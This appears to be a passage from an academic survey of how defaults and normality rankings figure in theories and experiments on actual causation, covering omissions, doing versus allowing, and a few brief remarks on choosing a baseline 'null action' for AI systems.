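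In the case of Assassin and Backup, Backup stays idle because Assassin poisons the coffee. Idleness is the default, so the selective method leaves this consequence out. When we reverse only the poisoning, Backup stays idle and Victim lives, so the death is an effect of the poisoning. In the corrupt bodyguard's case, giving the antidote led his colleague to add poison. That consequence is deviant, and neither method lets us omit it. When we reverse the antidote and the poison together, Victim still survives, so the antidote did not save him.

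We need the complete method when a variable has no single default. In another of Gallow's examples, a switch sends current to a lamp along either a left or a right wire. Filipa moves the switch from right to left in the morning, and Phoebe turns on the power in the evening. The switch will stay in either position if left alone, and neither position seems more of a default than the other. So we must include both the current in the left wire and the absence of current in the right one. When we reverse them together, the lamp stays lit, so Phoebe's action counts as a cause of the light and Filipa's does not.

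This verdict depends on describing Filipa's action as a position of the switch. We could just as well use a variable for whether she flips it, and in a different example Gallow treats flipping a switch as less default than leaving it alone. Under that description, the current in the left wire is a deviant consequence of a deviant act. The selective method lets us ignore the idle right-hand wire, and the same rules then make Filipa's flip a cause of the light, even though the switch, wires and lamp are unchanged. Hitchcock's inertial variables also support treating the flip as deviant, since the switch would have stayed on the right if she had not touched it.

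Gallow offers some rough signs that a value is a default. We would usually describe a default by saying "nothing happened", and we usually expect it to persist. It is also what we tend to imagine when we suppose that an event did not happen. If we suppose that a chef did not poison the president's food, we picture him preparing an ordinary meal, and if we suppose that he did not prepare an ordinary meal, we picture him standing about. Gallow therefore ranks standing about as the most default, then preparing the ordinary meal, then preparing the poisoned one.

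The last sign seems to depend partly on what a system is for. Poisoning a meal and cooking one both take work, and a chef left entirely alone might do neither. We seem to put the ordinary meal closer to the default because cooking is a chef's job. Gallow had earlier conceded, in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, that a theory that uses defaults is incomplete until it can identify them independently.

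### Laws of inertia

Maudlin, in *Causation, Counterfactuals, and the Third Factor*, looks for that independent source in the laws of nature. He imagines a Newtonian world in which particles exert forces on one another only at extremely short range. Particle P is at rest and then starts to move, and only particle Q has come close enough to affect it. We can be certain that Q set P moving. Suppose the surrounding space is full of devices that would have launched a replacement particle if Q had strayed from its path. We may no longer know what P would have done without Q, but we are just as certain that Q set it moving.

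Maudlin thinks this certainty comes from the form of Newton's laws. The law of inertia describes how a body moves when no force acts on it, and a further law describes how forces make it deviate. He calls any laws with this structure quasi-Newtonian. Effects, in the primary sense, are then deviations from inertial behavior, and causes are whatever appears in the laws of deviation. This partly answers the worry about circularity. Force is a quantity with its own place in the theory, so "acting" is not an unexplained causal notion in Newton's law.

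If fundamental physics had this form, defaults might be as objective as anything could be. Maudlin thinks it probably does not. In that case, there may be no principled way to pick out part of an event's history as its cause, and physics supports only the unexciting claim that everything in the event's past light cone (everything from which a signal could have reached it) caused it.

The defaults in ordinary causal thinking would then need another source. Maudlin suggests that common sense and sciences such as biology look for ways of dividing the world into parts with their own inertial states. We think of a nerve cell as resting until signals reach it and of a gun as not firing until something pulls the trigger. These generalizations have exceptions, but Maudlin argues that we can criticize them on objective grounds. If windows often shattered spontaneously, the rule that a window stays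 whole unless something hits it would be a poor guide to what broke one.

### Living bodies, a rock and a grid of cells

Hall himself raises difficult cases for this idea, the most familiar being living bodies. We ordinarily expect a person to survive the night, and we look for a cause only if they die. But a person on whom nothing acted would have no air and would die within minutes. Hitchcock accepts that the default depends on the level of analysis. In everyday biology the default is staying alive, but a physiologist, who sees how much work the body does to survive, might reasonably treat death as the default.

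A system's surroundings can also change what it does when left alone. Gallow suggests that once we take it for granted that someone's food is poisoned, their death may be the inertial outcome, though it would otherwise be a departure. This matters for Bodyguard, where the man left alone lives if we describe the system as a healthy man, but dies if we describe it as a man who has just drunk poison.

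Another of Hall's cases is a rock in a sealed room. When we say that the rock will stay where it is if nothing acts on it, we presumably mean if nothing new acts on it. The floor, the air and gravity already act on it, and if we removed them, as the test literally requires, the rock would have no reason to stay in the room. So we treat the rock, the floor and the air as a single system and ask what happens if nothing outside disturbs it. The answer is then clear, but we first had to decide which forces were part of the setting.

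A cellular automaton raises a deeper problem. It is a grid of cells in which a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and its neighbors' states. A cell can never be left alone, because its neighbors always help determine what it does next. Hall describes an automaton in which no state looks like "nothing happening", but suggests that we could still call a state inert if it persists when every cell is in it.

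Conway's Game of Life, an automaton that Maudlin discusses, illustrates this suggestion. Each cell is occupied or empty, and its next state depends on its current state and the states of the eight cells around it. A cell with fewer than two or more than three occupied neighbors will be empty at the next step. An empty grid therefore stays empty, while a full grid empties in one step. We can tell from the rules, without considering anyone's purposes, that "empty" is inert and "occupied" is not.

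Maudlin says that the Game of Life has no inertial laws, because an occupied cell has no natural tendency to remain occupied or to become empty. This is compatible with Hall's suggestion, which identifies a value that could serve as a default but can't be used to predict what one cell will do among a mixture of occupied and empty neighbors.

The suggestion is also equivalent to Hitchcock's Principle of Sufficient Reason plus the requirement that every cell have the same default. Under the principle, a cell should be at its default whenever the cells that determine it are at theirs, and a uniform grid meets this condition exactly when its state is inert. The added requirement rules out many of the arbitrary assignments that the principle alone allows. It makes sense for a grid of identical cells, but it has no obvious counterpart for a lightning strike and a match.

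Even on a grid, the number of inert states depends on the rule. Maudlin considers a variant of Life in which someone chooses the rule by tossing coins. A block of nine cells can be filled in 2⁹ = 512 ways, and for each one a coin toss decides whether the central cell will be occupied (heads) or empty (tails) at the next moment. Only two of the tosses affect inertness. "Empty" is inert if the toss for the empty block lands tails, and "occupied" is inert if the toss for the full block lands heads. So the chance is one in two that exactly one state is inert, one in four that both are, and one in four that neither is. If neither is, an empty grid fills up, empties again and keeps alternating forever. Hall's criterion is objective under all of these rules, but it identifies a unique default under only half of them.

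### Where the boundary falls

Many everyday defaults are objective in a modest sense. Given a description of the system and its surroundings, it is a matter of fact whether a switch stays in position or a file stays on a disk, and we can often check by waiting. But the description can vary, as Maudlin illustrates with an example from Michael McDermott. Someone catches a cricket ball that was flying towards a brick wall with a window behind it. Asked whether the catch prevented the ball from hitting the window, nearly everyone at first says no, because the wall would have stopped it. McDermott then asks whether the catcher or the wall prevented the hit, and nearly everyone changes their mind and credits the catcher, since the ball never reached the wall.

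Maudlin thinks both answers are legitimate. If we treat the window as a system by itself, the ball threatens it and the catcher deflects the threat. If we treat the window and the wall together as a protected window, a cricket ball is no threat, and there was nothing to prevent. Both descriptions give the same account of what would have happened in every case, but they differ on which objects can disturb the system, and so on what the catcher did. When a second, infallible catcher replaces the wall, people readily credit the first catcher. Maudlin explains this by saying that nobody naturally thinks of a window and a person as one object.

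These defaults vary mainly with where we draw the boundary of the system, how closely we look inside it and which variables we use, rather than with what anyone wants to happen. A physiologist whose description makes death the default does not want her patients to die. This is some progress towards a null action that doesn't depend on the designer's norms. But if several descriptions of one situation are equally accurate and each has its own default, more than one option will count as leaving the system alone, and we need another criterion to choose between them.

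A computer left alone can be far from idle. Maudlin says that we understand a computer as having an inertial state or an inertial motion, depending on the program, which continues until someone uses the keyboard or the mouse. For example, a machine might copy a company's records to another site every night. Somebody designed it to do that, but it is now a fact about the machine that it will keep sending out the records unless someone intervenes.

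## Normality rankings and where their content comes from

A machine that copies a company's records every night behaves normally in the sense that it does the same thing every night, but it behaves abnormally in another sense if the company has forbidden the copying. Defaults based on undisturbed behavior capture only the first sense. Halpern and Hitchcock allow for both in *Graded Causation and Defaults*. They add a ranking of possible situations, from more to less normal, to a causal model and let the model's users decide what makes a situation normal.

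### Ranking worlds

An extended causal model is a causal model together with a ranking of worlds. A world gives a value to every variable and need not obey the equations. In the forest fire model, one world has a dropped match, no lightning and no fire. The notation s ≽ t means that world s is at least as normal as world t, and s ≻ t means that s is strictly more normal. The ranking is a partial preorder, which means that every world is at least as normal as itself, and that if s ≽ t and t ≽ u, then s ≽ u. Two worlds can be equally normal or incomparable. If they are incomparable, the person doing the ranking declines to put either above the other or to call them equal.

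People seldom judge how normal a whole world is, but they often know what is typical for a single variable, such as that coffee does not typically contain poison. Halpern and Hitchcock give a rough guide for using these judgments to rank worlds. If some variables have more typical values in world s than in world t, and none has a less typical value, then s is more normal. If some variables have more typical values in s and others have more typical values in t, the two worlds are incomparable unless there is a special reason to rank them. The value of a variable that depends on others usually counts as typical when it obeys the variable's equation.

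Halpern and Pearl's definition of causation requires a witness, which is a world where the candidate cause and the effect are both absent and which shows that the effect depends on the candidate. The added clause uses the ranking to restrict this definition, requiring the witness to be at least as normal as the actual world. Halpern's *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) proposed an earlier version that considers only possibilities more normal than the actual world. Both versions draw on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller's finding that people imagining a different outcome tend to undo something exceptional rather than something routine.

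The ranking also grades causes, without affecting the equations. A candidate cause may have several witnesses, and its grade depends on the most normal one. We should be more willing to call a candidate a cause if its most normal witness is more normal than any of its rivals' witnesses.

The clause counts the match as a cause but not the needless antidote, even though the two cases have the same equations. The witness for the match is a world with no match, no lightning and no fire, which is more normal than the actual world. The witness for the antidote is a world in which Assassin poisons the coffee and Bodyguard adds no antidote. Assassin's action is less typical in this world than in the actual one, but Bodyguard's is more typical, so the two worlds are incomparable and the antidote is not a cause.

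This result depends on allowing worlds to be incomparable in normality. Halpern's earlier version ranked all worlds on a single scale, so he had to assume that a needless antidote is more normal than a successful poisoning. Huber (2013), in *Structural Equations and Beyond*, points out that the scale in an earlier paper by Halpern and Hitchcock gave these two worlds the same rank, which would make the antidote a cause after all.

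The case of the corrupt bodyguards is harder. The witness for the antidote is a world in which the first bodyguard gives no antidote and the second adds poison anyway. If adding nothing is typical for both men, this world is more normal than the actual one, because both worlds contain the poison but only the actual one contains the antidote. The antidote then counts as a cause of Victim's survival, though most people deny that it is one.

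Halpern and Hitchcock reply that we should rank the second bodyguard's possible responses to the first. Most typically he would never add poison, less typically he would add it only after the antidote, and least typically he would add it regardless. In the witness he adds poison without the antidote, which fits only the least typical response, so the witness is now incomparable with the actual world and the antidote is not a cause. This ranking seems reasonable, but it is hard to see why they would have made the revision if they had liked the first verdict. Blanchard and Schaffer's complaint that defaults are nearly a free parameter has some force here.

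### The neighbor who does not water the flowers

The formalism is at its most useful in disputes about omissions. Take the homeowner whose flowers die while she is on vacation. Let H be 1 if the weather is hot, W be 1 if her neighbor waters the flowers, and F be 1 if the flowers die:

- H = 1
- W = 0
- F = H and not W

These are the equations of the withheld antidote, with hot weather in place of the poison. The flowers' death depends on both the heat and the neighbor's omission, and each has one witness:

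| World | H | W | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cool (witness for the heat) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Watered (witness for the omission) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Halpern and Hitchcock use these three worlds to represent four views of omissions. Helen Beebee and Michael Moore deny that omissions are causes. In *Causing and Nothingness* (2004), Beebee discusses the view that causation is a relation between events, which requires rejecting many common-sense claims, such as that Jones's failure to close the fire doors was a cause of the fire. To represent the denial, we make 0 the typical value of both H and W. The cool world is then more normal than the actual one because its value of H is more typical, while the watered world is less normal because its value of W is less typical. The heat therefore has an acceptable witness and the omission has none.

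Phil Dowe and Ned Hall give omissions a secondary status. On their view, the watered world is at least as normal as the actual one, so the omission can be a cause, but the cool world is more normal than the watered one, so the heat is a better cause. David Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer hold that omissions are genuine causes. Schaffer argues that even heart failure and the firing of a gun involve causation by absences. We can represent their view by treating the cool and watered worlds as equally normal. Halpern and Hitchcock also suggest ranking the cool world slightly higher, but a preorder does not record how much more normal one world is than another, so only the tie clearly distinguishes this view from Dowe and Hall's.

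Sarah McGrath proposes that whether an omission causes an outcome depends on norms. An omission is a cause if both it and the outcome occur and the omitted act is a normal would-be preventer of the outcome. Suppose a neighbor doesn't water someone's flowers and they die. The world in which she waters them is at least as normal as the actual one if she had promised to, but less normal if she was out of town and nobody expected her to help.

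| View of omissions | Ranking | Is the omission a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Never causes (Beebee, Moore) | cool ≻ actual ≻ watered | No |
| Secondary causes (Dowe, Hall) | cool ≻ watered ≽ actual | Yes, but a weaker one than the heat |
| Always causes (Lewis, Schaffer) | cool and watered tied, both ≽ actual | Yes, as good as the heat |
| Causes if they breach a norm (McGrath), with a promise | watered ≽ actual | Yes |
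| Causes if they breach a norm (McGrath), with no promise or expectation | actual ≻ watered | No |

The heat is a cause on all four views, but the views have different drawbacks. If omissions are always causes, the other neighbors' omissions are causes too, just as the Queen's was in the gardener case. McGrath avoids this result, but a promise doesn't determine whether the neighbor is a better cause than the heat. The weather is more typical in the cool world and the neighbor's conduct is more typical in the watered one, so the two witnesses are incomparable under the rough guide.

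*Absence and Abnormality* raises the different objection that double-prevention mechanisms are counterexamples to McGrath's proposal and to another influential norm-based approach. In double prevention, one event brings about another by removing something that would have stopped it. Pulling a trigger, for instance, can release a catch that was holding back a spring. The gun fires because the catch is no longer in the way, and that absence is a normal part of how the gun works.

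The table reproduces the verdicts of these philosophers but not always their reasons. For example, someone can deny that absences are causes on the grounds that causation relates events, without thinking that absences are more normal than actions. The ranking is therefore adequate for comparing verdicts, but it doesn't explain why inaction should have a special status.

### Ranking inaction as normal

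A designer might nevertheless generalize the ranking in the first row and treat not acting as always more normal than acting. Any witness for an omission has to contain the omitted act. Under this rule, the act is less typical than its absence, so unless we allow some special exception, the witness is either less normal than the actual world or incomparable with it, and never at least as normal. The rule therefore excludes causation by omission, regardless of the equations and of how strongly the outcome depends on the omission. If an AI system monitoring a patient failed to raise an alarm, its silence could not count as a cause of the patient's death, even if the hospital had installed it to raise alarms.

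The rule also assumes that we already know which behavior is the inaction. Halpern and Hitchcock ask whether an action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath is doing something or merely not breathing. The witness is a world in which she breathes and dies. If breathing is the act, this world has an act in place of an omission, so it is less normal than the actual world, and her not breathing did not cause her survival. If holding her breath is the act, the same world has an omission in place of an act, so it is more normal, and holding her breath did cause her survival.

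An AI agent that handles payments raises the same difficulty. When it keeps a payment in a queue, we could describe the agent as holding the payment or as not releasing it. A designer who ranks inaction as most normal must first choose between these descriptions, and she can't use the ranking to do so.

### Three sources of normality

Halpern and Hitchcock use "normal" in several senses. Statistical normality concerns what usually happens. Prescriptive norms include moral rules, laws and policies, such as a company's rule that employees need a doctor's note to miss work. Functional norms concern how a heart or a car engine is supposed to work. An engine that breaks down falls short of a functional norm, though not a moral one.

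The authors think that people often use one kind of norm as a substitute for another. Someone who doesn't know how often people behave in a certain way may reason from how they ought to behave. Inferring how people ought to behave from how they usually behave can do harm. Less than a hundred years ago, for example, schools often forced left-handed pupils to write with their right hands, as most people do.

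The sources can also conflict. In a story by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, an office allows administrative assistants to take pens and forbids professors to, but both groups usually take them. One day a professor and an assistant take the last two, and the receptionist cannot write down a message. She would have had a pen if either had refrained. If we rank worlds by the policy, the world in which the professor refrains is more normal than the actual one, so his taking a pen is a cause, as most people in their experiment agreed. If we rank worlds by frequency, a world in which either person refrains is less normal than the actual one, because both usually take pens, so neither person counts as having caused the problem.

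Ranking normality by frequency can therefore excuse habitual harm. The machine that copies out records every night would not count as a cause of the resulting leak, because a night without copying would be less normal. The philosopher Jonathan Livengood similarly asked whether the neighbor who agreed to water the flowers could escape responsibility by cultivating a reputation for negligence. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that she would be just as blameworthy, but that people would call her less of a cause and assign some of the causal responsibility to the homeowner who chose her.

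Roles can conflict with morality too. Some readers objected that poisoning a drink is typical for an assassin. The reply is that it is still morally wrong, and unusual from the victim's point of view. This is sensible, but it requires deciding whose point of view counts. Frequencies require a similar choice, since what is usual for one individual may be unusual in that individual's population.

Halpern and Hitchcock also note that some norms can't help us identify causes, because we must already know what caused what to tell whether someone broke them. Their analysis of the pens works because we can tell that the professor broke the policy without first deciding what he caused. A policy of "don't cause problems" would be useless here. The same goes for an instruction that an AI system should have little impact. We would need a baseline to tell whether the system had obeyed, so we can't use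 the instruction to choose the baseline.

In *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic*, Beckers and Vennekens (2015) object to putting statistical and prescriptive norms into a single ranking. They use probabilities for what is likely and attach norms separately. In their version of the pen story, the professor has a 0.7 chance of taking a pen, and a norm replaces this with a much lower number when we ask how he should behave. They get the expected verdict about him only with the lower number.

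Beckers and Vennekens also reject the rule that a witness must be at least as normal as the actual world. In a hypothetical contest, you win a car if a ten-sided die lands on 1. If it doesn't, you get a hundred more throws and win only if none of them lands on 1. The first throw lands on 1, and you win. It seems obvious that this throw caused you to win, because you would almost certainly have lost otherwise. But every losing world contains at least one later throw of 1, which is atypical, so they argue that none qualifies as a witness under this rule.

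Their alternative multiplies the probability that the effect would not have occurred if something had prevented the cause by the probability that the cause would not occur. Here the first probability is very close to 1 and the second is 0.9, so the throw is a strong cause. If any number below 7 on the first throw had won the car, the second probability would be 0.4, and the throw would be a weaker cause but still a cause. Typical events can therefore be causes, and the designer can see which numbers describe the world and which express somebody's standards.

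### Is actual causation objective?

Halpern and Hitchcock expect critics to object that norms make causation subjective, socially constructed, value-laden, context-dependent and vague. They accept that actual causation has all these features but deny that this is a problem, because they look for objectivity in the equations instead. Judgments of actual causation serve to assign responsibility, so it makes sense for norms to influence them. Hitchcock and Knobe suggest that these judgments help people decide where to intervene to prevent similar outcomes.

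The traditional view also has a place for norms. Lewis held that causation is objective and that people pick out some causes and ignore others, a practice he called "invidious discrimination". Both sides agree that dependence is objective and selection is not, but they disagree about whether actual causation belongs with dependence or selection. This disagreement may not matter much to someone who wants a null action free of the designer's norms, since neither side claims that dependence alone determines which option is normal.

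The reply also does not imply that all rankings are equally good. Halpern and Hitchcock (2012), in *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models*, describe how a lawyer might defend a ranking in an arson trial. She could argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen lightning, that a statute prohibited fires in the forest at that time of year, and that a forest fire was a predictable result of lighting one. The jury can assess each of these claims. But Halpern and Hitchcock grant that no experiment could confirm a normality ranking the way interventions can confirm an equation.

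Huber prefers an objective ranking. He interprets a world's rank as how remote it is, in the sense that determines what would have happened if things had been different. His ranking has to respect the equations, so a world that breaks some of them is less remote than one that breaks those and others. He proves that we can recover the equations from such a ranking, so a causal model could use the ranking alone instead of both.

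Huber says that in the pen story, given the policy, the professor should not take a pen but still would, so it is more typical for him to take one. He thinks what Halpern and Hitchcock call typicality here is really an obligation. If he is right, an objective ranking would not explain why people single out the professor. It might not identify inaction either, since the least remote alternative to deleting one file could be deleting another.

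### Repairs to the ranking

Rosenberg and Glymour (2018), in *Review of Joseph Halpern, Actual Causality*, are much less sympathetic to normality. Halpern's 2016 book offers a simpler definition of causation, which holds other variables only at their actual values, and then several proposals for adding normality. Rosenberg and Glymour argue that each proposal creates new problems.

For example, suppose Suzy and Billy are now throwing at a bottle instead of the window. The simpler definition correctly counts Suzy's throw as a cause. Its witness is a world in which Suzy doesn't throw, and Billy throws but misses. Billy is an accurate thrower, so this world seems less normal than the actual one, and the normality clause would exclude it. Halpern responds that the world is not so abnormal. Rosenberg and Glymour compare this to arguing that something is true because one needs it to be true.

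The clause also fails when everything goes as it should. If a gardener waters her plants as usual, a world in which she neglects them is less normal, so the clause implies that her watering did not cause them to survive. Halpern can avoid this result by dropping the clause and only comparing how normal the witnesses of different causes are. A world in which the gardener neglects her plants is more normal than one in which the sun doesn't shine, so her watering becomes the best cause. But in the case of Suzy and Billy, the most normal witness is now a world in which neither throws, and Rosenberg and Glymour argue that Suzy's throw again fails to count as the cause by itself.

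Rosenberg and Glymour also test the theory on responsibility, its intended use. A gang leader and his obedient henchman shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot would have killed. The henchman shoots if and only if the leader does. Halpern's simpler definition makes the leader the only cause, because the victim would still have died if only the henchman had not shot. Rosenberg and Glymour call this morally intolerable and find that adding normality gives unacceptable or unclear results. The objection is weaker against *Graded Causation and Defaults*, which uses the older definition. That definition lets us suppose that the leader did not shoot, and the death then depends on the henchman's shot.

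One of Halpern's later proposals is more promising for a designer who wants to avoid norms, because it counts interventions. Two people, A and B, each set a switch to the left or the right, and a lamp lights if the switches match. B sees what A does and copies it. Halpern thinks B's action caused the lamp to light and A's did not. To show that the light depends on B, we change only B's switch. To show that it depends on A, we have to change A's switch and also stop B from copying. That takes two interventions, so B is the better cause.

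Rosenberg and Glymour object that this count cannot distinguish a match from the oxygen that lets it burn, since removing either takes one intervention. The count also cannot identify a null action, because setting an agent's action to "archive", "ask the user" or "produce no output" takes one intervention each.

The equations can still supply much of a ranking, as Halpern and Hitchcock show in their work on compact models. Even five two-valued variables give 32 worlds, which we could put in strict order in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways, so people cannot plausibly store a ranking world by world. Halpern and Hitchcock propose that, by default, variables typically obey their equations and the typicality of one variable is incomparable with that of another. We can then rank all eight worlds of the forest fire model by adding only that lightning is less typical than no lightning, and arson less typical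 than no arson.

But the rules do not supply those last two facts, because no other variable in the model determines whether lightning strikes or the arsonist drops a match. When someone builds a model to compare an AI system's options, usually no other variable determines the system's action either, so the action's typical value must come from elsewhere. The modeler could add a variable for the system's program and an equation that makes the action depend on it. The typical action would then be whatever the program specifies, and anyone who thought the program was faulty would need some other standard of normality to call it faulty.

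## How norms shift people's judgments of causing and allowing

People also have to settle on a typical value for someone's action when they judge what caused what, and psychologists can study how they do it. Experiments suggest that rules, roles and moral views affect what people compare an action with, not just frequencies or what a system does when left alone. A designer who borrowed people's idea of "doing nothing" would therefore probably borrow their values too.

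### Pens, signatures and wires

In Knobe and Fraser's pen experiment, each participant rated a single statement, either that the professor caused the problem or that the administrative assistant did, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe 2009) reports average ratings of 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant. The equations treat the two alike, so they do not explain the gap.

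Later studies varied the story to see what affects people's judgments. When Phillips and colleagues let both professors and assistants take pens, participants became less inclined to say that the professor caused the problem, although he did exactly what he had done before. Roxborough and Cumby kept the rule against professors taking pens but said that professors always took them and assistants never did, which made the assistant's act the less usual one. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) reports that participants still tended to pick out the professor as the cause, so in this story the rule influenced their judgments more than frequency did.

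Participants may simply have wanted to blame the professor, so Hitchcock and Knobe looked for cases in which someone or something breaks a norm and nobody deserves blame. Their questionnaire had 3,422 respondents, including 327 who were philosophy professors or had doctorates in the field. In one story, a hospital intern needs two signatures before he can give a patient a drug for kidney problems. The pharmacist checks the stock and signs. The attending doctor also signs, despite a hospital policy forbidding this use of the drug because of its possible side effects. The patient recovers and suffers no harm.

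Respondents agreed more that the doctor's decision caused the recovery (3.9) than that the pharmacist's did (2.5), even though nobody can be to blame for a recovery. The doctor's rating is still slightly below the midpoint of the scale, so respondents leaned against calling either one a cause, but less strongly for the doctor.

The other story has no people in it. A machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. The black wire belongs on the battery and the red wire belongs elsewhere, but one day both touch it. Respondents gave an average rating of 4.9 to the statement that the red wire's contact caused the short circuit and 2.7 to the same statement about the black wire. The philosophers' averages were 5.3 and 3.5. (Hitchcock and Knobe print the same two averages for the philosophers' answers about the drug, but with a test statistic that looks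 too small for so wide a gap, so one of those figures may be a misprint.)

This result is directly relevant to the search for a null action. The wires in the story differ only in where the machine's design requires them to be, and respondents used that design as their point of comparison without being asked. If they think about software the same way, their idea of its normal behavior will already include its designer's norms.

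Roles have a similar effect on omissions. In an earlier experiment by Knobe, oiling the machines in a factory is Lauren's job and not Jane's. Lauren forgets, and a machine breaks down. It would have kept running if either woman had oiled it. Two groups of 35 people each rated one of the women as a cause on a scale from 0 to 6, and the averages were 3.34 for Lauren and 0.37 for Jane. As with the gardener and the Queen, people judged two similar omissions differently, here because of how the factory had divided the work.

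Hitchcock and Knobe defend these judgments as a guide to where to intervene. Reminding Lauren to do her job restores the factory's plan. Asking Jane to do it instead might take her away from her own work, and the two would then have to coordinate. The same reasoning applies to good outcomes. If the hospital wanted more patients to receive the drug, encouraging the pharmacists would achieve little, since they sign anyway.

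This defense of the habit seems reasonable, but it assumes that the goal is to decide what to change. A designer may instead want to measure how much an agent altered, and the most useful comparison for correcting Lauren may not be the best one for that.

### Ending a life and allowing it to end

The distinction between doing and allowing harm is even closer to the one between acting and doing nothing. In *Moral appraisals affect doing/allowing judgments*, Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) found in two experiments that people are more likely to describe conduct as doing rather than allowing when they think it is morally bad.

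Knobe's *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist* describes one of their tests. An unconscious homeless man arrives in an emergency room, and a nurse connects him to a respirator. With it he could live for a week or two, but he would never wake up. Dr. Bennett disconnects the respirator, and the man quickly dies. One group of participants read that the doctor wanted to spare the man an undignified end. Another read that the doctor thought the man was a "bum" who was using up his time and resources. Participants then chose whether it was more appropriate to say that the doctor ended the man's life or that he allowed it to end.

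The first group tended to choose "allowed" and the second "ended". In both versions, the doctor makes the same movement and hopes the man will die. Even within the first group, people who thought euthanasia was generally wrong were less inclined to choose "allowed". Some participants may have chosen "ended" just to express disapproval, while seeing the events the same way as everyone else. That would make little difference to a designer who relies on such descriptions.

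*How do people use ‘killing’, ‘letting die’ and related bioethical concepts?* (2020) compares how 184 medical students and professionals and 122 laypeople described end-of-life decisions. The blog Ethical Psychology (2022) quotes the main findings. Participants described doctors who followed the patient's wishes as allowing the patient's life to end. Consent also affected whether participants saw a doctor as killing the patient, both when the doctor withheld treatment and when the doctor gave a lethal injection.

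Giving an injection requires voluntary movement. Hitchcock's rule of thumb treats such movement as deviant and keeping still as the default, so it captures only part of how people use these words. Their use also depends on the patient's wishes, which can't be determined from the doctor's movements alone.

In the other direction, Cushman and Young (2011) found that the difference between actions and omissions affects moral judgment mainly through judgments about causation. Together with the study by Cushman and colleagues, this suggests that moral and causal judgments influence each other. Someone might try to decide whether an AI system behaved acceptably by first asking whether it caused the harm or merely allowed it, but her answer may already depend on whether she thinks the behavior was acceptable.

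Defaults offer a way to describe these cases. Colombo (2024), in *Doing, Allowing, Framing*, builds on Hitchcock's self-contained networks, in which an effect stays at its default as long as its causes in the network stay at theirs. She defines doing harm as when the harm depends on the agent's conduct within a self-contained network, and allowing harm as when the network is not self-contained. Pushing a man into a pond departs from the default, and the push is enough to explain why he drowned. Jogging past a man who is already drowning is a default, so his death needs further explanation.

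People who assign different defaults will then apply the labels differently, even if they agree about all the events. Colombo mentions a parent who starves a baby: the parent only withholds food, but many people say the parent harms the baby. Her account can explain this if feeding the baby is the default, which makes withholding food a deviation. But her account doesn't establish that default, which comes from what we expect of parents.

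Colombo concludes that the distinction is a heuristic that usually tracks things that matter morally, such as the agent's intentions and how likely the harm was. She expects it to work well in familiar cases and to produce reasonable disagreement when cases are unfamiliar or poorly described, or when norms conflict. Much of what AI agents do is still unfamiliar, so people will probably disagree about which of their omissions count as allowing harm.

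### Imagining the cause absent or present

One explanation for why rules affect judgments about causes starts from the alternatives that people imagine. In an experiment by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, a truck driver runs a red light and kills Mr. Jones, who is on his way home. Some participants read that Jones had left work early, and others that he had taken an unusual route. When they completed a sentence beginning "if only", they tended to change whichever detail was unusual.

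Icard and colleagues turn this tendency into a measure of causal strength. Suppose that C is a possible cause of E and that both occurred. In their model, a person repeatedly imagines either that C is absent or that it is present:

- If C is absent, the person keeps the other relevant facts as they were and checks whether E disappears. This tests whether C was necessary.
- If C is present, the person lets the other facts vary and checks whether E still occurs. This tests whether C was sufficient.

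The measure is the proportion of these checks that C passes in the long run. Let P(C) be the chance of imagining C present, N the strength of its necessity and S the strength of its sufficiency. Then:

causal strength = (1 − P(C)) × N + P(C) × S

Icard and colleagues assume that P(C) rises both when C is common and when C is as it ought to be, so it need not match how often C happens. They leave open how people combine the two. Adam Bear and Knobe, who have studied this question, treat normality as a blend of the usual and the ideal. Breaking a rule could therefore lower P(C) even for something that happens every day, such as professors taking pens.

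Suppose that E requires both C and another factor, A, and that both are present. Without C, E never occurs, so N = 1. With C present, E occurs whenever A does, so S = P(A). The strength of C is therefore (1 − P(C)) + P(C)P(A). Let P(A) be 0.9. The strength of C is then 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99 if C is abnormal, with P(C) = 0.1, and 0.1 + 0.81 = 0.91 if C is normal, with P(C) = 0.9. C is a stronger cause when it is abnormal, like the professor in the pen story.

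The result reverses if either factor alone is enough for E. Removing C then makes no difference, because A still produces E, so N = 0. But C guarantees E whatever happens to A, so S = 1. The strength of C is therefore P(C).

| Causal strength of C, with P(A) = 0.9 | C abnormal, P(C) = 0.1 | C normal, P(C) = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| E requires both C and A | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Either C or A is enough | 0.10 | 0.90 |

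The formula also explains why the normality of one factor can affect how people judge another. Kominsky and colleagues told participants about Alex, who tosses a coin and rolls two dice. In one version, he wins if the coin lands heads and the dice total more than 2, which has a chance of 35 in 36. In another, the dice must total more than 11, which has a chance of 1 in 36. In both versions, Alex gets heads, rolls a 12 and wins. The formula gives the coin a strength of about 0.99 in the first version and 0.51 in the second, and participants were less inclined to credit the coin in the second. When either heads or a high enough roll was sufficient to win, the formula gives the coin 0.5 whichever total is required, and the required total made no difference to participants' judgments.

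Icard and colleagues designed their measure to fit results like these, so a new prediction is a better test. When either of two factors is enough to produce an outcome, an abnormal factor should seem less of a cause than a normal one. They ran two experiments with 480 online participants each, and kept 426 and 370 after excluding people who had misremembered the story. In one story, Billy and Suzy enter a room at the same time and set off a motion detector. Participants read either that Billy was allowed in the room or that he was not, and either that the detector responds to one person or that it takes two. The second experiment used unusual events instead of broken rules. Participants rated the factor whose normality varied, such as Billy's entry, as a cause on a scale from 1 to 7.

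| Average rating | Abnormal | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, both factors needed | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Rules, either factor enough | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Frequencies, both factors needed | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Frequencies, either factor enough | 3.89 | 4.67 |

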